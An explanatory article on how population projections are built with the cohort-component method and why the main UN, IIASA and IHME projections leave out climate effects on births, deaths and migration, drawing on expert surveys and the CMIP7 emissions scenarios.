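# Climate change in long-run population projections: how it could be included and why it usually is not

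## How population projections work and where climate could enter

A population projection calculates how many people of each age a country or the world will have in future, given stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Governments use projections over a few decades to plan schools and pensions. Climate researchers need them over a century or more, because the number of people affects both how much greenhouse gas the world emits and how many people are exposed to the consequences. Heat, failed harvests or rising seas may in turn change how many people die, have children or move. Nearly all published projections are climate-blind, meaning that they include no explicit effect of future climate change on births, deaths or migration. In a climate-sensitive projection, at least one of the three depends on future climate.

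### The cohort-component method

The arithmetic hardly varies from one producer to another. It starts from an accounting equation:

population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration

Net migration is arrivals minus departures. The equation is true by definition, so apart from errors in the starting count, all the uncertainty sits in the last three terms. The total alone is a poor guide to any of them, because people of 25 have most of the children and people of 80 die at far higher rates. Demographers therefore split the population by age and sex and carry each cohort (the people born in the same period) forward separately. This is the cohort-component method. For people of age x in year t:

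N(x+1, t+1) = N(x, t) × s(x, t) + M(x, t)

Here N is the number of people, s is the share of them who survive the year and M is net migration at that age. Births are the number of women at each age times the birth rate at that age, summed over all ages. The sum of the birth rates alone is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates.

An invented country of one million people illustrates one step of a projection. For simplicity, the age groups and the step each span 20 years, and nobody lives past 80. Women make up half of every age group and have an average of two children each, all between the ages of 20 and 39.

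| Age group | Now (thousands) | Share surviving the step | In 20 years (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 400 | 95% | 323 |
| 20–39 | 300 | 95% | 390 |
| 40–59 | 200 | 80% | 285 |
| 60–79 | 100 | 0% | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,158 |

Over the 20-year step, the 400,000 people under 20 become 380,000 people aged 20 to 39, and 10,000 migrants join them at the end. The number of women of childbearing age rises from 150,000 to 190,000, an average of 170,000. At a tenth of a child per woman per year, they have 340,000 babies, 95% of whom are still alive at the end of the step. Deaths in all age groups total 192,000, and the equation balances (in thousands): 1,000 + 340 − 192 + 10 = 1,158.

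Real projections differ from this mainly in using finer age groups and time steps. In 2022, the UN switched from five-year age groups and five-year time steps to one-year intervals for both (UN Population Division, *Methodology of the United Nations population estimates and projections*, 2024).

### Momentum, and why fertility takes over after 2100

Two children per woman is below replacement level, the fertility at which each generation just replaces itself. That level is about 2.1 where few people die young, and higher where many girls die before they can have children. The invented country still grew by 16%, and migration accounts for very little of that growth. If the same rates continue, the population reaches about 1,246,000 after 40 years before starting to fall. It grows for that long because it began with a large group of children who had yet to become parents. Demographers call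 this population momentum, meaning growth or decline caused by the current age structure.

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) attributes 79% of the world population growth it projects up to 2054, or around 1.4 billion people, to momentum. Momentum can also push population down. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN projects a third fewer women of reproductive age in 2054 than in 2024, so a recovery in births per woman would add fewer people the later it came.

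Population momentum fades within a few generations, and from then on the effect of fertility compounds. Each generation's size is roughly that of the previous one multiplied by the fertility rate and divided by 2.1. At 1.8 children per woman, each generation is 0.86 times the size of the last, so after seven generations, or about two centuries, a generation is a third of its original size. At 1.2 children, the factor is 0.57 and a generation shrinks to 2% over the same period. In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov calculate that the world would have 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 if fertility settles near 1.5, and 33 to 37 billion if it settles near 2.5.

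No other assumption in the method affects the projected world total nearly as much as fertility. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) ran the cohort-component method for 236 countries past 2100, varying one assumption at a time. Raising the eventual life expectancy from 100 to 120 years made little difference, partly because the extra years come after the childbearing ages. Leaving out international migration changed the UN's world total for 2100 by 12 million people, about 0.12%, though migration can matter a great deal for a single country. The date when fertility began to recover had a much larger effect. A return towards replacement level beginning in 2125 led to a stable world population of about 8 billion, while one beginning in 2175 could lead to a stable population as low as 2 to 4 billion if fertility had first fallen far enough.

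The result on life expectancy is of limited use for thinking about climate because it concerns deaths put off in old age. When someone dies at five or at twenty, the population also loses the children that person would have had.

### Projection and forecast

A projection is a calculation of what would follow from a set of assumptions, whether or not anyone believes them, while a forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. Projecting a population with two children per woman therefore doesn't make that fertility rate likely. Spears and colleagues present their results as "what if" calculations and refuse to attach confidence intervals because, they say, intervals would "communicate false precision" about a conditional exercise.

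The UN's figures are something of both. Its statisticians simulate several thousand possible paths for each country's fertility, mortality and migration. They publish the mean as the medium scenario, along with ranges that should contain the true figure with 80% or 95% probability. They urge users to look at the ranges as well as the mean, but most newspaper reports omit the ranges.

Such probabilities depend on the model and on recent data. A decade before its 2024 revision, the UN Population Division estimated a chance of around 30% that world population would stop growing this century. In the 2024 revision it raised the estimate to 80%, after fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China, turned out lower than expected. Probabilities should change with new evidence, so the revision doesn't prove the earlier estimate was faulty, but such a large change in ten years is a reason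 not to treat the ranges as settled.

### The main producers and their figures to 2100

Most of the population projections in circulation come from three organizations. The UN Population Division has issued 28 rounds of estimates and projections since 1951, and its numbers are the usual reference. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, produces projections with the Wittgenstein Centre for Demography and Global Human Capital. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, best known for its estimates of the causes of death, published its first projections in 2020 in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, a paper in *The Lancet*.

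IIASA's projections matter most for climate research, because they supply the population figures for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five scenarios of future population, education, income and politics. SSP1 describes a turn towards sustainability, SSP2 a middle road and SSP3 a world of rival regions with high fertility. In SSP4 inequality persists within and between countries, and in SSP5 economies grow fast on fossil fuels. Researchers routinely pair the SSPs with separate emissions scenarios, which are assumed paths of future greenhouse gas emissions.

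*Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers 200 countries from 2020 onwards. It divides people by age, sex and six levels of schooling, and each group has its own rates of birth, death and migration, so assumptions about schooling affect the projected number of births. In SSP2, each country's schooling expands along an average historical path. In SSP3, the rates at which pupils move on to the next level of schooling stay the same as in 2020. The starting populations come from the UN's 2022 revision, so any agreement between the IIASA and UN projections is not wholly independent.

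The table gives each producer's central result, starting from a world population of 8.2 billion in 2024. The SSP2 and IHME figures come from Pielke's *Birth dearth or baby boom*, which quotes the two institutes.

| Projection | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 revision | about 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| IIASA, updated SSP2 | 10.13 billion, 2080 | 9.88 billion |
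| IHME, 2020 reference scenario | 9.73 billion, 2064 | 8.79 billion (range 6.83 to 11.8) |

The gap between the first two rows has shrunk from roughly 2 billion to about 0.3 billion, because the UN has lowered its figure for 2100 by about 700 million in a decade and IIASA's update raised SSP2 by more than a billion. The world total also doesn't show how much individual countries change. The demographer Cohen (2020) points out that in IHME's forecast, 23 countries, including Japan and Spain, have at most half their 2017 population by 2100.

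The UN was due to publish a new revision of its population projections in July 2026 but did not. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), an article by the campaign group The Overpopulation Project, gives 2027 as the new date and aid cuts as part of the reason for the delay. The latest results on the UN Population Division's home page in November 2026 were from the 2024 revision, so those remain the current official figures.

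The UN's projections may already be too high. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published a model in which world population peaks at 9 billion in 2056, about thirty years earlier than in the UN's medium scenario. According to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), they estimate that world fertility in 2026 is about 2.2 or lower, which may already be below the global replacement level. They also find that fertility is falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting floor in any of them. The UN's estimate for 2024 was 2.25, so the main disagreement is about how much further fertility will fall, which past data cannot settle.

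### Projections to 2300

Few demographers project population beyond 2100. The UN did so in 2004, and in its central result the world's population settled at about 9 billion, but that stability came from the assumptions. *Dimensions of global population projections* recounts that all the fertility scenarios lay very close to replacement level. A population with replacement-level fertility stops changing once its momentum has run out.

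In the newest attempt, the IIASA demographer Samir KC extended four of the five SSPs to 2300. KC's reason, given in *Humanity after the peak* (2026), is that sea-level rise, changes in land use and long-lived infrastructure play out over centuries, but most of the population figures used with them stop at 2100. In the extension, countries and educational groups gradually converge on one fertility rate and one life expectancy. KC left out SSP4 because its premise of lasting inequality contradicts that convergence. IIASA reports the results in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). Under SSP2, with long-run fertility of 1.75, the world has about 4.2 billion people in 2300, 58% fewer than in 2100. Under SSP1 and SSP5 it has about 1 billion, and under SSP3 more than 15 billion. The highest scenario is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times in 2300.

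KC attaches no probabilities to these paths. Raftery and Ševčíková (2023) do so in *Probabilistic population forecasting*, where they extended the UN's statistical method to 2300 and had a panel of demographers review the output. Nater (2023), in *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, reports their median of 7.5 billion people in 2300 and their 95% range of 2.3 to 25.8 billion. That range depends partly on judgement. The model at first gave a lower limit of 1.66 for world fertility in 2300, and the panel objected that many countries are already below that. The final version lets world fertility fall as low as 1.2, but not for long, because Raftery and Ševčíková thought it plausible that people would act before the species was on a path to extinction.

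KC's projection of 1 billion people under SSP1 and SSP5 is well below that 95% range. Either those two pathways are very unlikely after 2100 or the range is too narrow at the low end. The range is somewhat suspect because Raftery and Ševčíková used the UN's 2019 data, and their median for 2100, 11.1 billion, is almost a billion above the UN's current figure.

### Where climate can enter

Climate change can affect the population total only through the three terms in the accounting equation that change it. In the invented country, these are the survival shares in the table, the two children per woman, and the 10,000 migrants. Any other effect of climate change, such as on incomes, schooling or the risk of war, changes the total through one of these terms.

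Climate affects births, deaths and migration mainly through food, water, heat and sea level. Extreme heat can kill people directly and also reduce harvests. A long drought may raise deaths among small children, lead couples to delay having another child, and push families to leave, all in the same district and decade. A rising sea can make land unusable and force its residents to move, which changes where people live more than how many there are. None of the projections to 2100 and 2300 described above has an explicit term for any of these effects. KC (2024) lists climate change among the forces that demographers cannot yet predict with comfortable certainty. By Nater's account, Raftery and Ševčíková left it out because they saw too little scientific consensus on the size of its global effects.

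## Why most projections leave climate change out

The demographers who make the main projections acknowledge that they leave climate out. In 2014 a team led by Patrick Gerland of the UN Population Division gave an 80% chance that world population would be between 9.6 and 12.3 billion in 2100. In Dialogue Earth, the journalist Tim Radford quotes the team's caveat that these figures ignore any harm to people from the environmental effects of rapid population growth. The 80% chance therefore applies only if no such harm occurs. The team added that several billion more people in Africa could cause severe shortages, with unexpected effects on deaths, births and migration.

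Muttarak, a demographer who was working at IIASA, similarly concludes in *Demographic perspectives in research on global environmental change* (2021) that neither the UN's nor IIASA's projections account for the possible effects of climate change. The same is true of national projections, according to CORDIS's *Population Dynamics under Global Climate Change*, a European Commission summary of the POPCLIMA research project, which runs to the end of 2024.

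IHME's projections come closest to including climate change. IHME relates death rates to risk factors such as smoking, so whether climate affects its projections depends partly on which risk factors it includes. Its 2020 projections drew on the 2017 edition of its Global Burden of Disease study, in which temperature was not a risk factor. The 2019 edition added high and low temperatures, so later IHME forecasts can include deaths from heat and cold. IHME projects births from women's education and access to contraception, neither of which depends on climate in its model. Its migration model includes deaths from natural disasters, but this would account for climate change only if IHME assumed that the number of disasters rises with warming.

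### The UN's method extends past trends

The UN projects life expectancy, fertility and migration separately, and none of its equations contains temperature, rainfall or sea level. The equation for women's life expectancy, from which the UN derives men's, is in words:

life expectancy next year = life expectancy this year + usual gain at that level + random change

The UN Population Division estimates the usual gain in life expectancy from records since 1950 for the country itself and the rest of the world. Gains are slow where life expectancy is very low. They speed up as fewer children die of infections, and slow again once most deaths come from the diseases of old age. The Division projects fertility in a similar way, with a usual fall at each level until the country's long decline is over. The UN's statisticians say this implicitly assumes that "the conditions facilitating fertility decline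 will persist in the future".

For net migration, measured per thousand inhabitants, the rule is different:

rate next year = long-run average + part of this year's gap from that average + random change

If a drought pushes emigration far above its average one year, the projected rate drifts back towards the average over the following years. Centuries of sea-level rise could shift the average itself, and the equation has no term for that. The UN mentions environmental factors among the causes of erratic migration but gives them no separate role in the calculation.

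Muttarak argues that a method of this kind excludes new breaks by definition. That is true of the equations, but the UN has already added an outside influence to one of them. HIV was a new break when it cut life expectancy across southern Africa. For the 60 countries where HIV prevalence among adult men or women has ever reached 1%, the UN now uses an extended model with terms for prevalence and treatment. The UN assumes that prevalence will fall to about a tenth of its 2023 level by 2100 and that treatment coverage will rise to 90% or 95%.

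A climate term could work in the same way, with an assumed path of temperature in place of the assumed path of HIV. But HIV is a single cause of death whose effect was already visible in mortality records, and the UN assumes that it will fade. Warming affects deaths from many causes. Its effect would probably grow, and it is harder to separate from everything else that changes death rates. Estimating the effect is therefore a bigger obstacle than the form of the equations.

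The UN's staff also override the equations when the results look implausible. In the 2024 revision they adjusted the path of life expectancy in 80 countries and areas, because the model's results seemed too optimistic in 56 and too pessimistic in 24. They also set long-run migration rates by hand for 32 countries and areas, including a net loss of 1.5 people per thousand a year for the Solomon Islands from 2040. They base these changes on comparison with other countries in the region and on knowledge of a country's history and context. Assessing a low-lying island state's prospects under sea-level rise would require a similar kind of judgement.

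### The SSPs exclude climate impacts by design

IIASA's best-known projections, the SSP populations, leave out climate change for a different reason. Brian O'Neill and colleagues, who set out the SSP concept in 2014, defined each SSP as a reference case without climate change or climate policy so that other researchers could add the climate and its effects separately.

Leaving climate change out is meant to keep researchers from counting its effects twice. Suppose a projection without climate change gives a country 50 million people in 2080, and a researcher estimates that heat and drought will have reduced that by 2 million, to 48 million. If the projection had already included that reduction, the researcher would subtract it again and get 46 million.

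The rule also lets researchers combine one society with several climates. They can compare the effects of 2°C and 4°C of warming on the world of SSP2, and any difference comes from the climate because the population is the same. If population depended on temperature, every SSP would need a separate population projection for each emissions scenario.

This is a good reason to leave climate out of the starting population in studies of impacts, but it doesn't justify using that population as a forecast. SSP2 has 9.88 billion people in 2100 whether the world warms by 2°C or by 4°C, and the figure reflects neither climate until someone adds the effects of warming. Impact researchers often estimate those effects for harvests or flood damage, but they rarely feed the results back into the number of people. *Towards climate-sensitive population projections*, an abstract for a 2023 statistics congress,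 describes doing so as a step that demographers must still take, with models that quantify the effects on fertility, mortality and migration.

Users therefore need to know which step a population figure comes from. The usual error is to assume that an SSP population already includes the effects of climate change because it belongs to a set of climate scenarios.

### Thin evidence and the judgement of experts

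Muttarak's review supports Raftery and Ševčíková's doubts about the size of climate's effects, and also finds conflicting evidence about their direction. For example, extreme heat can reduce conceptions, but parents who lose a child may have another. Some studies find that environmental change increases migration, while others find that it keeps people where they are. The evidence on deaths is better, but most studies cover only one hazard.

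Weak evidence is a better reason to distrust any single estimate of climate change's effect on population than to leave the effect out. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the effect is exactly zero, with no uncertainty. If studies disagree about whether births will rise or fall, zero may be a reasonable central guess, but the range around the projection should be wider than if nobody expected an effect.

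Producers of projections don't apply this standard of evidence everywhere. The UN writes that any long-range assumption about international migration is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect", but still projects migration to 2100. They treat migration and climate differently because the cohort-component method requires a migration figure, even if that figure is zero, but doesn't require a climate term.

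IIASA also used expert opinion in the projections it published with the Wittgenstein Centre in 2014 and updated in 2018. In 2011 and 2012, more than 550 population experts were surveyed on a long list of arguments about what would drive births, deaths and migration. The list included climate change as a possible influence on deaths and migration. According to Muttarak, the experts largely dismissed it, presumably because there was little research on it at the time. If so, their answers mostly reflected the lack of studies and were not independent evidence that the effect is small.

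In 2023 IIASA, the UN Population Division and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a new survey. *Global Demography Expert Survey on the Drivers and Consequences of Demographic Change* (Icardi, Gailey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the migration experts mostly agreed that climate change would increase immigration. The European Commission's similarly titled slides, *Global Demography Expert Survey on Drivers and Consequences of Demographic Change*, give further results and date the earlier survey to 2010 and 2011, a year earlier than Muttarak does. The table combines the two sources.

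| Suggested effect of climate change | Experts' response |
|---|---|
| Heatwaves affect older people more, in countries with low mortality | Agreement |
| The risk of infectious disease rises, in countries with high mortality | Agreement |
| Attitudes to having children change, in countries with low fertility | Disagreement |
| Immigration rises | Mostly agreement |
| Sea-level rise and political instability drive migration | Disagreement |
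| Lack of resources limits people's ability to migrate | Disagreement |

The two answers about rising migration can be consistent because the experts were judging different statements. Someone can expect climate change to bring more immigrants without accepting that sea-level rise will cause political instability and thereby drive people out. Each expert also answered for a country of their own choice. If many chose countries that attract migrants, their agreement that immigration will rise is little evidence about the places people would leave.

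Experts now accept that climate change will add to deaths, a clear change since the earlier survey. They still expect life expectancy to rise across the world's regions, so they evidently think gains from medicine and development will outweigh the harm. The survey collected numerical estimates of fertility and life expectancy in 2050 and 2100, but not of how much of any change would be due to climate. Some experts may have lowered their figures to allow for heat and disease, and a projection based on those figures would include a climate effect that nobody could separate out.

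The sample is also limited. The survey had 237 respondents, fewer than half as many as the earlier one, and most were members of the main demographic associations. Their answers show how opinion among demographers has changed, but not what people who study heat, harvests or coasts think.

### Why demographers and climate scientists worked apart

The evidence is thin partly because few demographers tried to produce any. Muttarak cites a survey, published in 2012, of 970 members of the main international association of demographers. Environmental and climate issues were not among their key interests. They considered population ageing the most important population issue of the next 20 years, followed by mass migration and HIV/AIDS. Major demographic conferences held very few sessions on the environment.

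Muttarak says a bitter older dispute is one of the main reasons projections leave climate change out. In 1972 the Club of Rome's book *The Limits to Growth* argued that population and the economy could not keep growing on a finite planet. In its computer model, pollution and food shortages raised death rates, a kind of feedback that today's projections lack. Economists such as Julian Simon answered that technology would overcome the shortages. Many scholars used the fear of shortages to argue for population control, which some governments pursued through coercion. Many demographers came to see the subject as ethically tainted. They were also reluctant to blame global warming on countries with fast-growing populations that emit very little.

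Many demographers also thought that climate belonged to economists and geographers. Studying it required satellite data and spatial statistics that few of them had learned to use, and funding bodies tended to judge proposals within a single discipline. Some of these obstacles are now smaller. Many household surveys record where people live, so researchers can match births and deaths with local weather records. Muttarak argues that demographers already have the statistical tools they need.

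The separation shows in the way the two fields connect their models. Climate researchers have long used a simple identity for environmental impact:

I = P × A × T

In the equation I = PAT, applied to carbon dioxide, I is total emissions, P is population, A is income per person and T is emissions per unit of income. The equation calculates emissions from population. Muttarak proposes replacing P with P(I), so that population also depends on the environmental impact. This makes the calculation circular, but a model can still update population and emissions in turn, because emissions in one year affect the climate, and so the population, in later years.

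Official statisticians probably also leave climate change out to avoid political controversy. To include it, a statistical office would have to choose an emissions scenario, and so take a view on whether governments will keep their promises to cut emissions. The UN would also have to tell particular member states that they will lose people. This motive is plausible but poorly documented, and the same offices can't avoid controversy altogether, since they have to make assumptions about future immigration, which is at least as contested.

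Forecasters could publish a separate scenario that includes climate effects, without changing the official central figure. The UN's 2024 revision already has thirteen scenarios, eight of which differ only in fertility. Three of those eight are new and show what would happen if births to teenagers fell in different ways.

### What a climate-blind projection assumes

Defenders of projections that leave out climate change can argue that the past data already reflect its effects. The records the UN uses run from 1950 to 2023, and the world warmed for most of that time. If heat and drought slowed the rise in life expectancy, the measured gains are already smaller as a result, and projections that extend those gains carry that reduction into the future.

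Suppose that life expectancy in a country would have risen by 2 years per decade without warming, but warming reduced the rise by 0.1 years per decade. A statistician who extends the observed rise of 1.9 years per decade for seven decades includes a climate loss of 0.7 years in the projection, even though the calculation doesn't use temperature data. If warming continues at the same pace and each further tenth of a degree does the same harm as the last, the projection is right. If the harm per decade doubles, the true loss is 1.4 years and the projection includes only half of it. Subtracting the full 1.4 years from the projection would overcorrect, because 0.7 years of that loss is already included.

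A projection that leaves out climate change is therefore still consistent with a warming climate. It rests on the assumption that warming will have no effect on population beyond what past trends already reflect. For the UN's figures, that assumption is doubtful in three respects.

Future temperatures will exceed those in the records. Most of the data come from a world less than 1°C warmer than the 1850 to 1900 average. The UN expects temperatures to rise 1.2°C above today's level even if every country keeps its emissions pledges, according to the Associated Press' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate change* (2026). Some effects may grow steadily with temperature, while others may accelerate or begin only at a threshold. Researchers can't use past trends to tell which will happen if no population has yet lived in the relevant conditions.

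Some of the records also come from countries whose climates differ from those of the countries being projected. In the UN's method, countries at an earlier stage of development broadly follow the path of those further ahead. Many of the countries ahead are temperate, and they passed through the middle levels of life expectancy when the world was cooler. To limit how fast life expectancy can rise at high levels, the UN used the maximum ages at death recorded in countries such as Sweden and Norway. The projection for a hot country therefore reflects the climate effects that the leading countries experienced, which may be very different from its own.

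The UN treats disasters as temporary. It assumed that life expectancy everywhere had returned to its pre-pandemic path by 2024, and it left the pandemic years out when fitting the model. It also smoothed the figures for five countries and territories where conflict, COVID-19 or environmental disasters had recently raised death rates, so that their life expectancy returns to the model's path by 2026. One is Libya, presumably because of the 2023 flood that killed thousands of people in Derna. This is sensible for a single disaster, because death rates normally fall again afterwards. But if disasters become more frequent, a method that assumes a full recovery from each one will miss the change.

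The argument that past trends already contain the effects of climate is strongest for the next decade or two, when temperatures will still be close to those in the records. It weakens steadily after that. By 2100, and even more by 2300, it amounts to a guess that those effects barely change with temperature.

### Climate-blind populations in a changed climate

Researchers who estimate how many people will face future heatwaves or floods usually combine a map of the hazard with a projection of where people will live. The hazard map assumes a warmer world, but the population projection includes no additional effect from warming.

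In 2025 a team led by Luke Grant published estimates in *Nature* of people's lifetime exposure to heatwaves. The team called a person's exposure unprecedented if the chance of experiencing that many heatwaves in a pre-industrial climate would be less than 1 in 10,000. By that definition, 52% of people born in 2020 will have unprecedented exposure if warming is limited to 1.5°C, and 92% if it reaches 3.5°C by 2100. The team took the number of people in each age group and the length of their lives from projections that leave out climate change.

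Using the same population in both cases is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of warming, but the result is misleading if read as a forecast of what people will live through. Someone who dies in a heatwave at 30 experiences fewer heatwaves than someone who lives to 80, so adding heat deaths to the population projection would reduce the measured exposure. A lower figure in such a study could mean either that people were safer or that more of them had died.

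Migration causes a similar problem for population maps. In 2016 Bryan Jones and Brian O'Neill published projections that distribute the SSP populations over a global grid with cells about 14 kilometres wide at the equator. As Muttarak recounts, they warned that the map would be wrong if people left drought-stricken regions or coasts threatened by the sea. It would show too many people in the places they left and too few in the places they moved to, even if the world total were correct. Jones and O'Neill recommended making the effect of climate on population a high priority for future work. Researchers have used such grids to estimate climate risk, so the error can affect those estimates too.

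### Attempts to include climate

In July 2023 a Swiss government programme launched a discussion group on population projections and climate change at the World Statistics Congress, in a session described in the International Statistical Institute's *Addressing climate change in population projections*. The organizers observed that population projections do not yet include climate, although climate scenarios always take population into account. They were still trying to establish whether climate-sensitive projections are possible and useful, particularly for official statistics. Muttarak spoke, and the discussants included Samir KC of IIASA and John Wilmoth, then director of the UN Population Division, so producers of both the SSP and the UN projections took part.

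POPCLIMA, Muttarak's project, set out to estimate the effects of climate on births, deaths and migration separately and then combine them in a projection. By the end of 2024 it had studied birth rates in Mexican municipalities from 1985 to 2020, deaths from extreme temperatures in several parts of Europe, and the effect of increasing dryness on migration within 72 countries. It had also examined whether worry about climate change affects people's plans to have children in five European countries.

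Some of this work corrects estimates that were too high. Researchers often predict heat deaths by counting the people who will be over a fixed age, such as 65, and applying today's risk to them. In 2024 Simon Lloyd and colleagues on the project argued that this overstates the risk from population ageing. They prefer to define old age by remaining life expectancy, since a 70-year-old in a healthier future population may be no frailer than someone a few years younger today.

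The CORDIS report describes the projections as the next step, once the project has brought its evidence together. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Future Population Dynamics under Climate Change Feedback*, a doctoral project by Jakob Gregor Zellmann with Muttarak and others, covers both steps on a smaller scale. It reviews the literature, estimates how climate affects demographic variables and uses those estimates to project population, with the states of Mexico as its case study.

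## Predicting one region's climate a century ahead

To make a country's births, deaths or migration depend on climate, a demographer first needs a projection of that country's climate. Researchers assume a path of greenhouse gas emissions, use climate models to calculate the resulting changes in temperature and rainfall, and then add local detail with a further calculation. For a given path of emissions, scientists can give a reasonable range for how much the world as a whole will warm, but they often can't say whether one region's rainfall will rise or fall.

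### The emissions scenarios of 2026

Most projections of future climate come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres worldwide run the same experiments and compare the results. Its seventh round, CMIP7, uses seven new emissions scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes their design. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates the warming in each with FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates global temperature but not local weather. The paper gives a range of warming for each scenario, based on 841 versions of FaIR that are all consistent with past warming.

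| Scenario | Main assumption | Population and economy | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | SSP3 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 continue unchanged | SSP2 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | High emissions to mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP5 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium emissions to 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP2 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
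| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | SSP2 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Later cuts, then removals exceed emissions | SSP2 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | SSP1 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The central estimates run from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, a difference of 1.7°C. The range for the medium scenario alone is just as wide, so knowing future emissions exactly would still leave a large uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to them.

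Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and warn against treating the medium one as the most likely, but researchers can still estimate the probability of different amounts of warming within each scenario. Under the medium scenario, Hausfather finds that the world passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110, with a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Under the high scenario, it passes 2°C in the 2040s and 3°C in the 2080s. When Hausfather (2026) published similar odds in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected in a comment that the scenarios carry no likelihoods and that the high one was meant only for exploration. Pielke is right about the scenarios, but the odds are still meaningful if read as conditional on emissions following the given scenario.

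Like the SSPs, the scenarios leave out harm from climate change to avoid counting it twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that this omission matters most in the high scenario, where the harm would be greatest. That scenario combines the most populous SSP with the most warming, but the warming doesn't reduce the population or its emissions. A demographer doesn't have to keep that pairing, because the designers expect users to combine each climate with other social and economic pathways.

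### What the retirement of the old highest scenario changes

The previous round's highest scenario, SSP5-8.5, reaches 4.7°C in 2100 in the same simple model. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped emissions that high as implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends. The decision was theirs because the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, doesn't develop or own the scenarios. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) made this point about the IPCC's role in *Factcheck*, after Donald Trump wrote that the panel had admitted an error.

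Many studies of harvests, deaths and migration used SSP5-8.5 or its predecessor, RCP8.5, and often wrongly described it as "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario's designers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy available at the time. They estimate that such scenarios led to about 3.5°C of warming on average, so progress in policy and technology has lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. The rest of the gap between the old scenario and the new medium one reflects how extreme the old one was.

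The older studies are still useful if the reader changes the dates. In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, the world passes 3°C under SSP5-8.5 in the 2060s. An effect that a study reports for the 2060s under that scenario would therefore occur roughly in the 2080s under the new high scenario, and around 2110 under the medium one. The population will have changed by then, so it is safer to multiply the old study's effect per person by the population at the later date. Sea level needs separate treatment because it depends on how long the world has been warm as well as on how warm it is.

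Discarding the old results altogether would be a mistake. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC has raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming. The high scenario also reaches about as much warming by 2150 as RCP8.5 did by 2100, which matters for anyone projecting population beyond this century.

### First results from the new models

The full climate models have only begun to run the new scenarios. Around 14 centres intended to deliver the high and very-low scenarios by 1 July 2026, according to the *2026-02-12 update* (2026) from input4MIPs, the group that prepares the models' input data. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guest post* that those two come first so that researchers on regional climate and impacts can start work. By November, scientists were presenting results from the first submitted data, including trends in sea surface temperature,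 at a seminar announced in EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026). Regional projections still rest on the previous round, CMIP6.

The new models may give wider ranges than the old ones. Earlier rounds prescribed the amount of CO2 in the air, while most CMIP7 runs prescribe emissions and let each model calculate how much the oceans and land absorb. A model in which forests and soils absorb less CO2 as they warm will show more warming from the same emissions.

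### Three sources of uncertainty

In 2009 the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the uncertainty in climate projections into three parts. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions. Model uncertainty arises because models respond differently to the same emissions. Internal variability is the climate's own fluctuation, such as a run of dry decades caused by slow changes in the ocean.

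They took 15 models, each run under three scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to the temperatures from each run. They measured internal variability by the departures from these curves, model uncertainty by the spread among different models' curves for the same scenario, and scenario uncertainty by the spread among the scenarios' averages.

For the world's average temperature, internal variability matters mainly in the first decade or so. Model uncertainty then becomes the largest source of uncertainty, until scenario uncertainty overtakes it late in the century, once the emission paths have diverged. For a smaller area such as the British Isles, internal variability is larger and stays important for longer, because warm spells in one place are not offset by cold ones elsewhere.

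In 2011 Hawkins and Sutton applied the method to rainfall in regions about 2,500 kilometres across and found a different pattern. Internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere in the first decade, and in many regions until the third. After that, model uncertainty generally dominated. The choice of scenario made little difference at any date, except near the poles at the end of the century.

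An invented example shows why. Suppose the models on average project a 5% fall in a region's rainfall by late in the century, and the standard deviations are 3 percentage points for emissions, 10 for models and 5 for internal variability. If the three are independent, their squares add:

total = √(3² + 10² + 5²) = √134 = 11.6 percentage points

Knowing the emissions path exactly would remove the 3 and reduce the total uncertainty only from 11.6 to √125 = 11.2. A perfect climate model would remove the 10 and reduce the total to 5.8. With the full 11.6 and a normal distribution, the 95% range runs from a 28% fall in rainfall to an 18% rise, and the chance of an increase is about one in three. A study that presents results for three emissions scenarios from a single climate model covers only the smallest of these three uncertainties.

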